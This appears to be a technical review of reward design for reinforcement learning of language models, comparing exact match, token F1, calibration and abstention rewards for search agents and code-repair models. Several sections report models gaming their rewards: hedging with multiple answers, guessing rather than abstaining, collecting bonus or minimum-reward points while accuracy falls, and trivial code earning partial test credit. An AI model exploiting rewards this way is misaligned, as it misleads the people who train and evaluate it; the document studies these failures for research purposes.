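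| Reference | F1 of "Lisbon" | F1 of "Lisbon Porto" | Advantage of "Lisbon" without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon (60% of questions) | 1 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +1 |
| Porto (40% of questions) | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.03 | +0.20 |

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the update favours the list on average, because "Lisbon" scores higher more often but its losses are much larger than its wins. With the division, all wins and losses have the same size, so the update favours "Lisbon". GRPO can therefore remove F1's incentive to hedge.

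Whether it does depends on the other answers in the group. If a third of the rollouts answer "Lisbon", a third "Porto" and a third give both cities, listing both has an average advantage of +0.27, compared with +0.11 for "Lisbon". The model might learn to list both cities at first and then return to "Lisbon" once "Porto" on its own has become rare. Expected rewards show which answer scores best on average, but they don't fully predict what a model will learn. For example, they don't predict that some search agents stop answering.

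### Why reward shaping can leave the best answer unchanged

Partial credit resembles reward shaping, an older technique in which designers add rewards for progress so that a system learns faster. These added rewards can encourage the wrong behavior. For example, if a system riding a simulated bicycle is rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away, it can collect rewards forever by riding in circles.

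Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a potential Φ(s), for example an estimate of how close it is to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then adds the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. Ng and his co-authors proved that adding this reward keeps the best policy the same, and that no other form of added reward guarantees this for every task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the idea through cycles. With γ = 1, whatever the bicycle gains by approaching the goal it loses by moving away, so a full circle earns 0.

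With γ = 1, the additions over a whole attempt cancel except at its two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every attempt at the same question starts from the same state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for all attempts. If the potential at the end, Φ(s_T), is 0, shaping changes every attempt's total reward by the same amount, so it can't change which answer is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) drew attention to this condition for tasks that end.

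Partial credit on the final answer violates the condition. Suppose a model drafts "Lisbon Porto", which has a potential of 0.67. Potential-based shaping would add 0.67 for the draft and subtract it when the model submits its answer. With an F1 reward, the model keeps the 0.67. The reward acts like a potential that varies between final answers, so it can change which answer is best.

Replacing partial credit with potential-based shaping would provide no signal in plain GRPO, because shaping adds the same amount to every rollout's total and leaves the advantages unchanged. Shaping can help only if the training method assigns credit to individual steps, which GRPO doesn't. Partial credit does produce a signal in GRPO, but only because it ranks final answers, and that ranking may also change which answer is best to give.

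### Guessing or saying "I don't know"

Under exact match, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never optimal under any grader that gives only 0 or 1 and gives 0 for abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

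They mainly criticize how models are evaluated. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and they argue that competition on such benchmarks keeps models guessing. A training reward that gives no credit for "I don't know" also favors guessing. This applies even to models that can search, because guessing still has a higher expected score when the search fails to find a clear answer.

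Partial credit usually makes guessing even more worthwhile. Suppose a question asks for the day and month of someone's birthday, and the model doesn't know. A random date is right about once in 365 attempts, so its expected reward under exact match is 0.003. Under token F1 it is about 0.06, roughly 20 times as much, because a guess earns partial credit if only the day or the month is right.

The effect on a GRPO update can be larger than you would expect from these small numbers. In a group with four random guesses and four answers of "I don't know", exact match rewards at least one guess about 1% of the time, and otherwise the update is zero. F1 gives at least one guess some reward about 39% of the time, and each time the update pushes the model away from "I don't know".

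The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues suspect that its rubric may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. A finer scale rewards honesty only if it ranks honest uncertainty above confident errors.

On the other hand, partial credit can reward a less specific answer, such as "July 1776". Token F1 does this only if the answer shares words with the reference. "Sometime in autumn" earns 0 against "30 September", even though it is true.

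#### Penalties for errors and credit for abstaining

A more direct remedy is to make errors cost something. Kalai and colleagues propose that an evaluation state a confidence threshold t in the question, give 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtract t/(1−t) for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, answering pays on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. They want the threshold stated because the model then knows how cautious to be, whereas with a hidden penalty no single level of caution is best.

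This scheme might not produce the intended threshold when used as a GRPO reward. If a group contains only "I don't know" and one repeated guess, dividing by the standard deviation again makes wins and losses the same size, so the update favours answering whenever p is above 0.5, however large the penalty is. Groups with several different guesses don't have this exact problem, but the threshold can still shift.

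The other option is to reward abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for answering "I don't know" to the usual right-or-wrong rewards. Moderate values of this reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives 1 for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty, and 0 for an error. A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by abstaining unless it is certain of the answer. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way abstained on only 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The model didn't exploit the reward fully, presumably because training stopped short of the optimum or something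 else in the setup kept it answering.

These schemes are harder to combine with token F1, because the decision to answer would depend on expected overlap. Suppose abstaining earns 0.5, and a model is sure to get the month and year of a date right but has almost no chance of getting the day right. Giving a full date would earn about 0.67 on average, so the model would do better to give a date that is almost certainly wrong than to abstain.

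#### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². In the city example, "Lisbon" with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, "Porto" with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16, and "Lisbon" with a confidence of 1 earns 0.20. The model should give the likelier answer and state its true confidence.

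This doesn't make abstaining better than guessing, since even a poor guess has a small positive expected reward. But the model has to report low confidence when it is guessing, and a user can then ignore those answers.

Damani and colleagues point out that replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score can favor wrong answers. "Lisbon" with a confidence of 0.6 would then earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

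A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the Brier version answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. The calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer and was wrong 37% of the time would have an error of 0.37, so the ordinary reward seems to have produced a model that almost never expressed doubt.

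On other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.21 after training with the calibration reward, so the improvement partly carried over. A second model, trained only to predict whether the first was right, also reduced the calibration error on the original task to 0.07, but this requires training and running two models.

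The proof that the calibration reward favours the likeliest answer requires c to be either 0 or 1. If c were a graded score instead, the best q would be the expected score, and the expected reward would be

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}[c] - \text{Var}(c)$$

The variance term favours hedged answers because their scores are very predictable. "Lisbon Porto" always gets the same score, so it would earn 0.67 with F1 and 0.50 with Jaccard, compared with 0.36 for "Lisbon" under either. With F1, naming one city would be the better choice only if its probability exceeded 0.82, up from 0.67 without the variance term. Jaccard alone never makes listing two cities better than naming the likelier one, but with the variance term, naming one city would be better only above 0.71.

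## Does partial credit for matching words train better search agents?

Search agents are a useful test of these arguments because several research groups have trained them with both exact match and token F1 as rewards. The agent gets a question, such as who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. It writes a search query, and a program adds the best-matching Wikipedia passages to its context. The agent can then search again or give a short answer. In this example, one search finds the year, 1812, and a second finds the president, James Madison. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the training update excludes the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them.

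Researchers use the term "multi-hop" for questions that need such a chain of facts. Common multi-hop test sets include HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA need only a single fact.

Search-R1 and ReSearch, both from 2025, set the pattern for later work. Search-R1 rewards only exact matches, while ReSearch uses token F1 with a small minimum reward for well-formed answers. Experiments comparing the two kinds of reward, on agents with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters, have produced conflicting results about which is better.

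### Opposite results at 7 billion parameters

Song and colleagues found a large advantage for F1. They trained the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2Wiki, with 16 rollouts per question. A short first stage rewarded the model for searching and for using the right format, regardless of its answer. In the second stage, they tried three answer rewards. The table gives the share of test questions that each trained agent answered with an exact match.

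| Answer reward in training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 36.3% |
| Containment match | 53.4% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 50.5% |
| Token F1 | 58.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% | 53.0% |

The agent trained on exact match had the lowest average exact-match score, but nearly all of the gap comes from 2Wiki and Bamboogle. On HotpotQA, it scored only 3 points below the agent trained on F1 and slightly above the one trained on containment match.

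The agent's 2Wiki result looks like a breakdown rather than slower learning. It scored 29.0% by exact match, 29.0% by containment match and 30.0% by token F1, so its wrong answers shared almost no words with the references. That would happen if it often gave no usable answer. On HotpotQA, it scored 55.0%, 62.0% and 69.3% on the same measures, which is a normal spread. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, reached 32.6% on 2Wiki by containment match without searching or extra training. The strictness of exact match doesn't by itself explain why the agent did well on one training set and so badly on the other, though Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions.

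The containment-match agent, whose reward gives no partial credit, also came close to the F1 agent. Partial credit may therefore explain little of F1's lead over exact match in this experiment.

The three rewards also differed in scale. Exact match and containment match gave +1 or −1, F1 gave between 0 and 1, and a badly formatted rollout lost 2 points under all of them. A correct answer in a bad format therefore scored −1 under every rule. That is the same as a well-formatted wrong answer under exact match, but a full point lower under F1, so the F1 agent had a relatively stronger incentive to get the format right. The difference in scale probably isn't the main cause of the gap, since containment match used the same scale as exact match and worked well. Jayadas and colleagues point out that the comparison used a single seed, meaning one random starting point for each reward, so chance could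 explain much of the gap.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, got the opposite result with models from the same family. They used PPO, not GRPO, to train Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 3 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on all seven sets.

| Answer reward in training | 7B, exact match | 7B, token F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, token F1 |
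|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

At 7 billion parameters, the agent trained on exact match scored higher than the one trained on F1, even when both were tested on F1. At 3 billion parameters, the two scored nearly the same. During the first 250 steps, while training was still stable, the 7-billion-parameter agent trained on F1 gave answers about 18% longer than the one trained on exact match. This is consistent with F1's incentive to add a second candidate answer or extra words, although other explanations are possible.

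### When the agent stops answering

The larger problem for the F1 agent was that it answered fewer questions, which Xu and colleagues call answer avoidance. They found that sharp drops in its training score coincided with drops in the share of questions it answered, while its accuracy on those questions stayed fairly stable.

Their explanation is that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn 0, so nothing in the reward stops the model from drifting into giving no answer at all. To fix this, they subtracted 0.1 if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered:

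$$R = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. After a search, a wrong answer now earns 0 and a missing answer earns −0.1. The penalties ended the collapse and raised the 7-billion-parameter agent from 0.391 to 0.429.

The explanation seems incomplete, because exact match also gives 0 for both a wrong answer and a missing one. If anything, F1 should encourage answering more than exact match does, since even a poor guess sometimes earns partial credit. Equal rewards for wrong and missing answers can explain why nothing corrected the drift once it began, but not why it began under F1 and not under exact match. Chance is one possible cause, since the results include one score per reward and don't show how much it varies between runs.

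The comparison also lacks an agent trained with exact match and the same penalties. F1 with penalties beat plain exact match by 0.024 at 3 billion parameters but by only 0.007 at 7 billion, where exact match still scored higher on PopQA and Bamboogle. The penalties, rather than the partial credit, could account for some or all of the lead at either size.

### Nine runs on a small model

Jayadas and colleagues at Leiden University ran the comparison with the best controls, on the smallest model. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on MuSiQue, using five rollouts per question. They compared exact match, plain token F1, and F1 with ReSearch's minimum reward. Each reward had three runs with different seeds, and runs with the same seed used the same question order.

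They tested the agents on 51,713 questions from the seven sets. The training questions all came from MuSiQue, so the other six sets were new to the agents. The table shows the average exact-match score of each run's best checkpoint in the first 180 steps, the longest stretch that all nine runs completed. Before training, the model scored 0.092.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
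| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Token F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Token F1 with minimum reward | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

All nine agents improved greatly, but the agent trained with the exact-match reward came last at every seed. It also came last on token F1 and containment match, so the ranking doesn't depend on the measure. If the choice of reward made no difference, exact match would come last at all three seeds with a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, and the probability that any one of the three rewards would do so is 11%. With only three seeds, this is suggestive but not strong evidence that the choice of reward matters.

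The exact-match agents failed to finish more often, but they were not clearly worse at answering. On the four multi-hop sets, 22.8% of their rollouts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum reward. Among finished rollouts, every agent did best on those with two searches, where the exact-match agents were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for plain F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the minimum reward.

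A rough calculation suggests that unfinished rollouts could account for most of the gap. If all finished rollouts were equally accurate, failing to finish 22.8% of rollouts instead of 12.7% would lower the score by about 12%. The actual score was 11% lower under exact match than under plain F1, although that figure also covers the single-fact questions. But the agents that failed to finish more often may have left the harder questions unfinished, which would make their finished answers look better. Jayadas and colleagues therefore treat the comparison of finished rollouts as descriptive.

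At the start of training, 72 to 75% of rollouts produced no valid answer, mostly because they hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. By the end, the share that hit the limit had fallen to about 1% under either version of F1, but was still 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% across the three seeds under exact match. Exact match rewards finishing only if the answer is completely right, and fewer than 5% of rollouts were early in training. F1 gives a finished answer with one correct word a higher score than a rollout that hits the limit.

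This fits the argument that exact match leaves too few groups with both successes and failures. The exact-match runs also had the smallest gradients at every seed, as you would expect if many groups contributed nothing to the gradient. But Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how often all rewards in a group were equal, so they present this explanation as a hypothesis.

#### A late recovery

Their result is also less clear over longer training. Only the seed 44 runs continued for a full pass through the training questions (310 steps). The exact-match agent's score rose from 0.249 to 0.318, slightly above the 0.309 for F1 with the minimum reward. Plain F1 reached 0.352, so its lead over exact match shrank from 6.9 to 3.4 points. Jayadas and colleagues say they can't rule out that exact match only learns more slowly at first. Several runs were still improving when the computing budget ran out.

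They also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same test questions they used to report its score. Picking the best of 18 or more noisy measurements inflates every score, possibly by different amounts for different rewards. Exact match trailed plain F1 by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points, and they consider only the last gap clearly larger than this effect. So the evidence that exact match learns worse in the first 180 steps depends heavily on one seed, and exact match later recovered with that seed.

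### A small reward for a well-formed wrong answer

Jayadas and colleagues took the minimum reward from ReSearch, apart from one formatting requirement that they dropped. The rule is

$$r = \begin{cases} F_1 & \text{if } F_1 > 0 \\ 0.1 & \text{if } F_1 = 0 \text{ and the rollout is well formed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 0.1 replaces an F1 of zero and isn't added to other scores, so an answer with an F1 of 0.5 still earns 0.5. As a result, a 20-word answer that contains the one-word reference answer has an F1 of 0.095 and earns slightly less than the 0.1 given to a short answer that is entirely wrong.

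The rule mainly separates finished rollouts from unfinished ones, as Xu and colleagues' penalty does. Suppose four of the five rollouts in a group give wrong answers that share no word with the reference, and the fifth gives no answer. With plain F1, all five earn 0 and the group contributes nothing to training. With the minimum reward, GRPO gives the four wrong answers advantages of +0.5 and the unfinished rollout −2. GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, so the rule strongly encourages the model to finish.

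The results match this. At seed 42, the agent with the minimum reward gave a valid answer 98.2% of the time, compared with 89.3% for plain F1. But its exact-match score was only 0.9 points higher, and at seed 44 plain F1 was ahead by a similar margin. The minimum reward got the agent to finish more often, but most of the additional answers were evidently wrong.

The minimum reward also makes training curves misleading. An agent that learns to give well-formed but wrong answers can raise its average reward from 0 to 0.1 without getting anything right. In the first training steps, the average reward was already more than 50% higher with the minimum reward than with plain F1, although the exact-match rates were nearly the same. At seed 44 the highest reward even went with the lowest accuracy:

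| Reward | Highest average reward in training | Highest exact-match rate in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| Token F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Token F1 with minimum reward | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The exact-match rates were almost equal, but someone who compared only the reward curves would conclude that the minimum reward worked best and that exact match worked much worse than the other two. A fair comparison needs a common measure and questions that the agents haven't trained on.

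### Did exact match cause very long answers?

Containment match does not penalize extra words. As expected, Song and colleagues found that agents trained on it often wrote long answers that included the right one along with irrelevant material.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, report the same behaviour under what they call exact match. In preliminary experiments, their model wrote excessively long answers to increase the chance of including the right one, so they used F1 instead. But strict exact match gives 0 to an answer with even one extra word, so this strategy would have earned nothing.

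The most likely explanation is that their early experiments used containment match but called it exact match. For their tests, they define exact match strictly, as equality after normalisation, but they don't state the matching rule or give any figures when they describe the training problem. Without the training code for those early experiments, the rule remains uncertain. Their observation is reasonable evidence against a reward that ignores answer length, but it provides little evidence about strict exact match.

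### One practitioner's F1 runs

Verma describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent that had problems under several rewards. With a reward for correctness alone, it stopped improving at around step 2,000, when it was still worse than a published 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent. Verma then switched the reward to F1, removed the division by the standard deviation, and discarded groups in which all rewards were equal. Training recovered and the agent improved somewhat, but it still often answered from memory when it should have searched. Because Verma made these changes together, the improvement can't be attributed to F1 alone.

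The book's most striking figures are harder to interpret. In one chapter, Verma writes that the agent's F1 reward held at 0.50 while its exact-match score fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A later chapter gives the same numbers for a reward with five parts. That reward adds to F1 a bonus for using the retrieved text and subtracts penalties for too many searches, repeated queries and malformed search calls. The later chapter sets the figures in a step-by-step timeline, so they probably belong to the five-part reward. In that case they show an agent collecting the extra points while its answers got worse, which isn't a failure of F1 on its own. (A later remedy makes the extra points depend on correctness.)

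In another run, Verma trained the agent with F1 alone. The agent searched repeatedly without improving its answers, its training collapsed, and Verma stopped the run near step 600. Under otherwise similar conditions, training with the five-part reward did not collapse. Verma's explanation is that several different rewards are unlikely to all stop providing a signal at once. Like Xu and colleagues' result, this suggests that training on F1 alone can be unstable, though their agent stopped answering and Verma's kept searching.

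A single set of runs like this is weak evidence. Verma evaluated one later version of the agent twice, each time on 500 questions per test set, and got average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't established why the scores differ, but the 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. Some of the earlier evaluations used only about 36 questions per set, for which Verma calculates a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Settings unrelated to the reward also had large effects. Raising the agent's limit to four turns increased its multi-hop accuracy by about 15 points, more than most of the differences between rewards in this section.

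### Why do the experiments disagree?

The three direct comparisons differ in so many ways that no single difference can be isolated.

| Experiment | Model size | Training method | Training questions | Better plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7B | Reinforce++ | Hard questions from HotpotQA and 2Wiki | Token F1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3B and 7B | PPO | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Exact match |
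| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B | GRPO | MuSiQue | Token F1 |

Model size can't fully explain the difference, because Song et al. and Xu et al. got opposite results with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Size may still matter indirectly, since smaller models give fewer exactly right answers at the start of training.

The training method is a more plausible explanation. F1 did worse than exact match only under PPO, where exact match could be expected to do relatively well. Unlike GRPO, PPO can learn from a question even if every answer to it is wrong, because it compares each reward with a prediction that may be above 0. This helps explain why exact match did well, but not why the F1 agent stopped answering. Xu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler method, apparently under exact match. GRPO averaged 0.433 and REINFORCE 0.437, compared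 with 0.422 for PPO, though GRPO was the least stable of the three. They don't report how exact match compares with plain F1 under each method, which would be the most useful comparison here.

The prompt could matter too. Xu and colleagues compared the rewards using a prompt that lets the agent search or answer without first writing out its reasoning. Under exact match, switching to this prompt had raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's score from 0.403 to 0.422, a gain more than half as large as the 0.031 gap between the two rewards.

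Sun and colleagues trained agents of 3 and 7 billion parameters with F1, using a prompt that requires reasoning. They added no format reward because the agents consistently produced well-formed responses without one. Wan and colleagues also trained a competitive 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO and F1, with no penalty for leaving a question unanswered. So plain F1 doesn't always lead to answer avoidance at this size. The direct prompt may have made avoidance more likely, but testing this would require training with F1 under both prompts.

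Group size probably explains part of the Leiden result. With five rollouts and an exact-match rate of 4.5%, only about 21% of groups would contain both successes and failures if all questions were equally hard. With 16 rollouts, 52% would. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that larger groups might work as well as a graded reward, but Song and colleagues used 16 rollouts and still got poor results from exact match.

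The difficulty of the training questions seems to explain all three results best. For the second stage of training, Song and colleagues kept only questions that a similar 7-billion-parameter model had needed at least 10 attempts to answer. Exact matches were therefore probably rare at the start, as they were in the Leiden experiment. Xu and colleagues trained on standard question sets, which include many questions that need only one fact, so their models probably had more early successes to learn from. Jayadas and colleagues measured an untrained 3-billion-parameter model from the same family at 0.199 on the seven test sets, about twice the score of their own untrained model. On this account, partial credit helps when exact matches are rare and matters much less when they are common. This is still a guess, because none of the three experiments varied difficulty while comparing the rewards.

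Whether the agent keeps answering may matter more than any of these settings. Exact match left the most questions unanswered in the Leiden runs, and plain F1 did in Xu and colleagues' runs. In both cases, the reward with the most unanswered questions ranked last. Accuracy on the answered questions varied much less. Jayadas and colleagues take a similar view of the disagreement and add that nobody yet knows what predicts answer avoidance. Their own agents, trained with plain F1 and no protection against answer avoidance, didn't develop it. Comparing exact match and F1 over several seeds, with the same penalty for a missing answer, would show how much of the difference is due to partial credit.

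Even then, matching words may not be the best way to reward a search agent. Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with a small language model's verdict in place of F1, kept the rest of the training the same, and saw much better results over three runs. Part of the advantage may be specific to their test, because the larger language model that graded the final answers agreed with the smaller one 97.6% of the time. The agent was therefore trained on nearly the same judgments that determined its score. But word overlap also gives high scores to wrong dates and names, and neither larger groups nor a penalty for missing answers would correct that.

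## Does similarity to a reference work when many different answers are right?

A factual question usually has one right answer and a few accepted wordings, but a software bug can have dozens of correct fixes, and a good explanation can take many forms. When many answers are right, even a capable model will rarely match the reference exactly. A graded similarity reward can still give rollouts different scores, but it may score a wrong answer that resembles the reference above a right one that doesn't.

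Suppose a function should accept anyone aged 18 or over, and the reference solution is `return age >= 18`. The table shows how similar six versions of this line are to the reference, character by character, and how many of four tests each passes. The tests use the ages 10, 17, 18 and 30.

| Line | Correct? | Similarity | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return age >= 18` | Yes | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
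| `return age > 18` | No | 0.97 | 3 of 4 |
| `return age <= 18` | No | 0.94 | 1 of 4 |
| `return not age < 18` | Yes | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |
| `return False` | No | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
| `return 18 <= age` | Yes | 0.63 | 4 of 4 |

The line `return age <= 18` gives the wrong result for every age except 18 but scores 0.94. A function that rejects everyone scores slightly higher than a correct line that swaps the two sides of the comparison.

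GRPO would train the model on this ranking. In a group containing the two wrong comparisons and the two correct rewrites, the wrong lines `age > 18` and `age <= 18` get advantages of +1.00 and +0.77, while the correct lines `not age < 18` and `18 <= age` get −0.24 and −1.53. Exact match would give all four a reward of 0 and leave the model unchanged, which is better than training it to produce the wrong comparisons.

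### Rewarding patches that look like the developers' own

Despite this problem, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used text similarity to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than most in these comparisons, to repair real software. They avoided rewards based on running the code because real projects take a lot of computing to run and often lack a ready-made environment.

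Their training tasks came from public GitHub projects. Each task combined a bug report, the relevant code files and the patch the developers had accepted.

1. The model reads the report and the full contents of the files, reasons about the cause, and writes its edits as pairs of old and new text.
2. A program checks the format. If the edits are malformed, the reward is −1.
3. Otherwise, the program converts the edits to a standard patch format and compares the result with the developers' patch. The reward is their similarity, between 0 and 1.

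For the comparison, Wei and colleagues used `SequenceMatcher`, a tool in Python's standard library. It finds the longest run of characters that both texts share, then does the same with the text to the left and right of that run, and so on. If M is the number of matched characters and T is the total length of both texts, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

This has the same form as token F1, but it depends on order. For `return 18 <= age`, the tool matches "return", the space after it, and "age", which is 10 characters in all. The two lines have 32 characters in total, so the similarity is 2 × 10 / 32, or 0.63.

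The prompt included some files that the developers hadn't changed. In earlier experiments without such files, the model had learned to edit every file it was shown.

Wei and colleagues tested the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests for checking each repair. The table gives results for one attempt per bug with the correct files provided, except that the majority vote combines 20 attempts.

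| Model | Correctly formatted | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Original model, majority vote | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Trained on worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% must come from formatting, since the original model rarely produced a usable edit. A better comparison is the model trained on worked examples, which formatted its edits equally well but whose repair rate was 5.2 percentage points lower. Repairs counted only if they passed tests, so the similarity reward did more than teach the model to imitate what a patch looks like.

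The ablation replaced similarity with exact match and kept the rest of the training the same. After 1,600 steps, the average exact-match reward was still about zero. The model trained with exact match learned the format about as well as the one trained with similarity, but it repaired fewer bugs. The penalty for bad formatting explains this pattern. If nearly every well-formed patch earns 0 and every malformed one earns −1, the model can learn to format its edits from groups that contain both kinds, but it can learn which repair is better from almost no group.

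Similarity clearly beats exact match here, but mainly because almost no patches matched the reference exactly. The experiment doesn't show how similarity compares with a reward that recognises different correct patches. Wei and colleagues warn that their reward may discourage the model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

### Is a low similarity score worth anything?

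A patch with a similarity of 0.4 to the reference may be a partially correct fix, a complete fix written differently, or unrelated code that shares common symbols. Yet GRPO can turn small differences between such scores into large advantages.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, tried two ways of dealing with this when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair code. One was to set every similarity below 0.5 to zero, so that a group in which every patch scores below 0.5 has no effect on the model.

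The other was to compare meaning instead of text. They asked a 72-billion-parameter coding model whether the new patch and the developers' patch were equivalent in meaning, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the reward. Under both kinds of similarity, a patch identical to the reference earned 1, a patch that left the code unchanged earned 0, and one that couldn't be parsed earned −1. Without the rule for unchanged code, leaving a bug in place could score high on text similarity, because a buggy line often differs from its correction by only a character or two.

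The table shows the share of bugs repaired on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four attempts per bug. In the last column, the prompt contained four files chosen by an automatic search that might have missed some of the right ones.

| Reward | Scores below 0.5 set to zero | Correct files given | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | No | 42.6% | 41.2% |
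| Text similarity | Yes | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Judged similarity | No | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Judged similarity | Yes | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that text similarity is unreliable below 0.5, while the judge's scores remain informative even when low. The results are consistent with this, but the differences are tiny. Adding the cutoff to text similarity improved results by 0.2 and 0.4 points, or one and two bugs out of 500. The judge outperformed plain text similarity by 0.4 and 1.1 points. Averaging over four attempts reduces the noise from sampling answers, but doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

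Changing the maximum length of the training prompts had at least as large an effect. With the judge as the reward and the correct files given, the models repaired between 42.8% and 44.1% of bugs, depending on that length. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that low text similarity harms training, and the extra computation needed to run a 72-billion-parameter judge produced at most a small improvement.

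A cutoff of 0.5 also doesn't help with the age check, where every wrong line scores above 0.6. It removes score differences among dissimilar patches, but a near copy with one wrong symbol still gets nearly the full score.

### Running the code instead

If a program can run the model's code against tests, it doesn't need to compare the code with a reference. For example, `return 18 <= age` and `return age >= 18` pass the same tests because both give the right results. The remaining choice is whether to reward the model for each test its code passes or only for passing all of them.

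In the age example, partial credit gives `return age > 18` a reward of 0.75, which seems reasonable because only the boundary is wrong. But `return False` gets 0.50 without checking the age. If every other rollout in its group crashes, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would a correct solution. In many tasks, one answer is right for a large share of the inputs, so a model can get partial credit without solving the problem.

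Wang and colleagues used the stricter rule in a separate stage of training on competitive programming, where a rollout earned 1 if its code passed every test and 0 otherwise. After this stage, scores on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, rose from 72.4% to 74.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to 71.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. These gains show that the strict rule can work, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it works better than partial credit.

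They also chose problems that suit a yes-or-no reward, removing those that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in all eight attempts and those that a much stronger model never solved in eight. Among the remaining 9,800 problems, groups of attempts with both successes and failures should be fairly common. Wei and colleagues used their exact-match reward without this filtering, and matching a developer's patch character for character is much harder than passing its tests.

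Tests remove the dependence on wording, but someone still has to check that they cover enough cases. If the age check were tested only on 10, 17 and 30, `return age > 18` would earn full marks despite being wrong for 18. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded problems whose tests covered too few unusual cases, as well as problems where comparing the program's output with a stored output would reject valid solutions.

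Wang and colleagues added a small penalty to this reward to make the model reason in the language of the question. In mathematics, they gave −1 to any rollout that mixed languages. In programming, this unexpectedly made the results worse, so they gave those rollouts 0, the same as wrong code.

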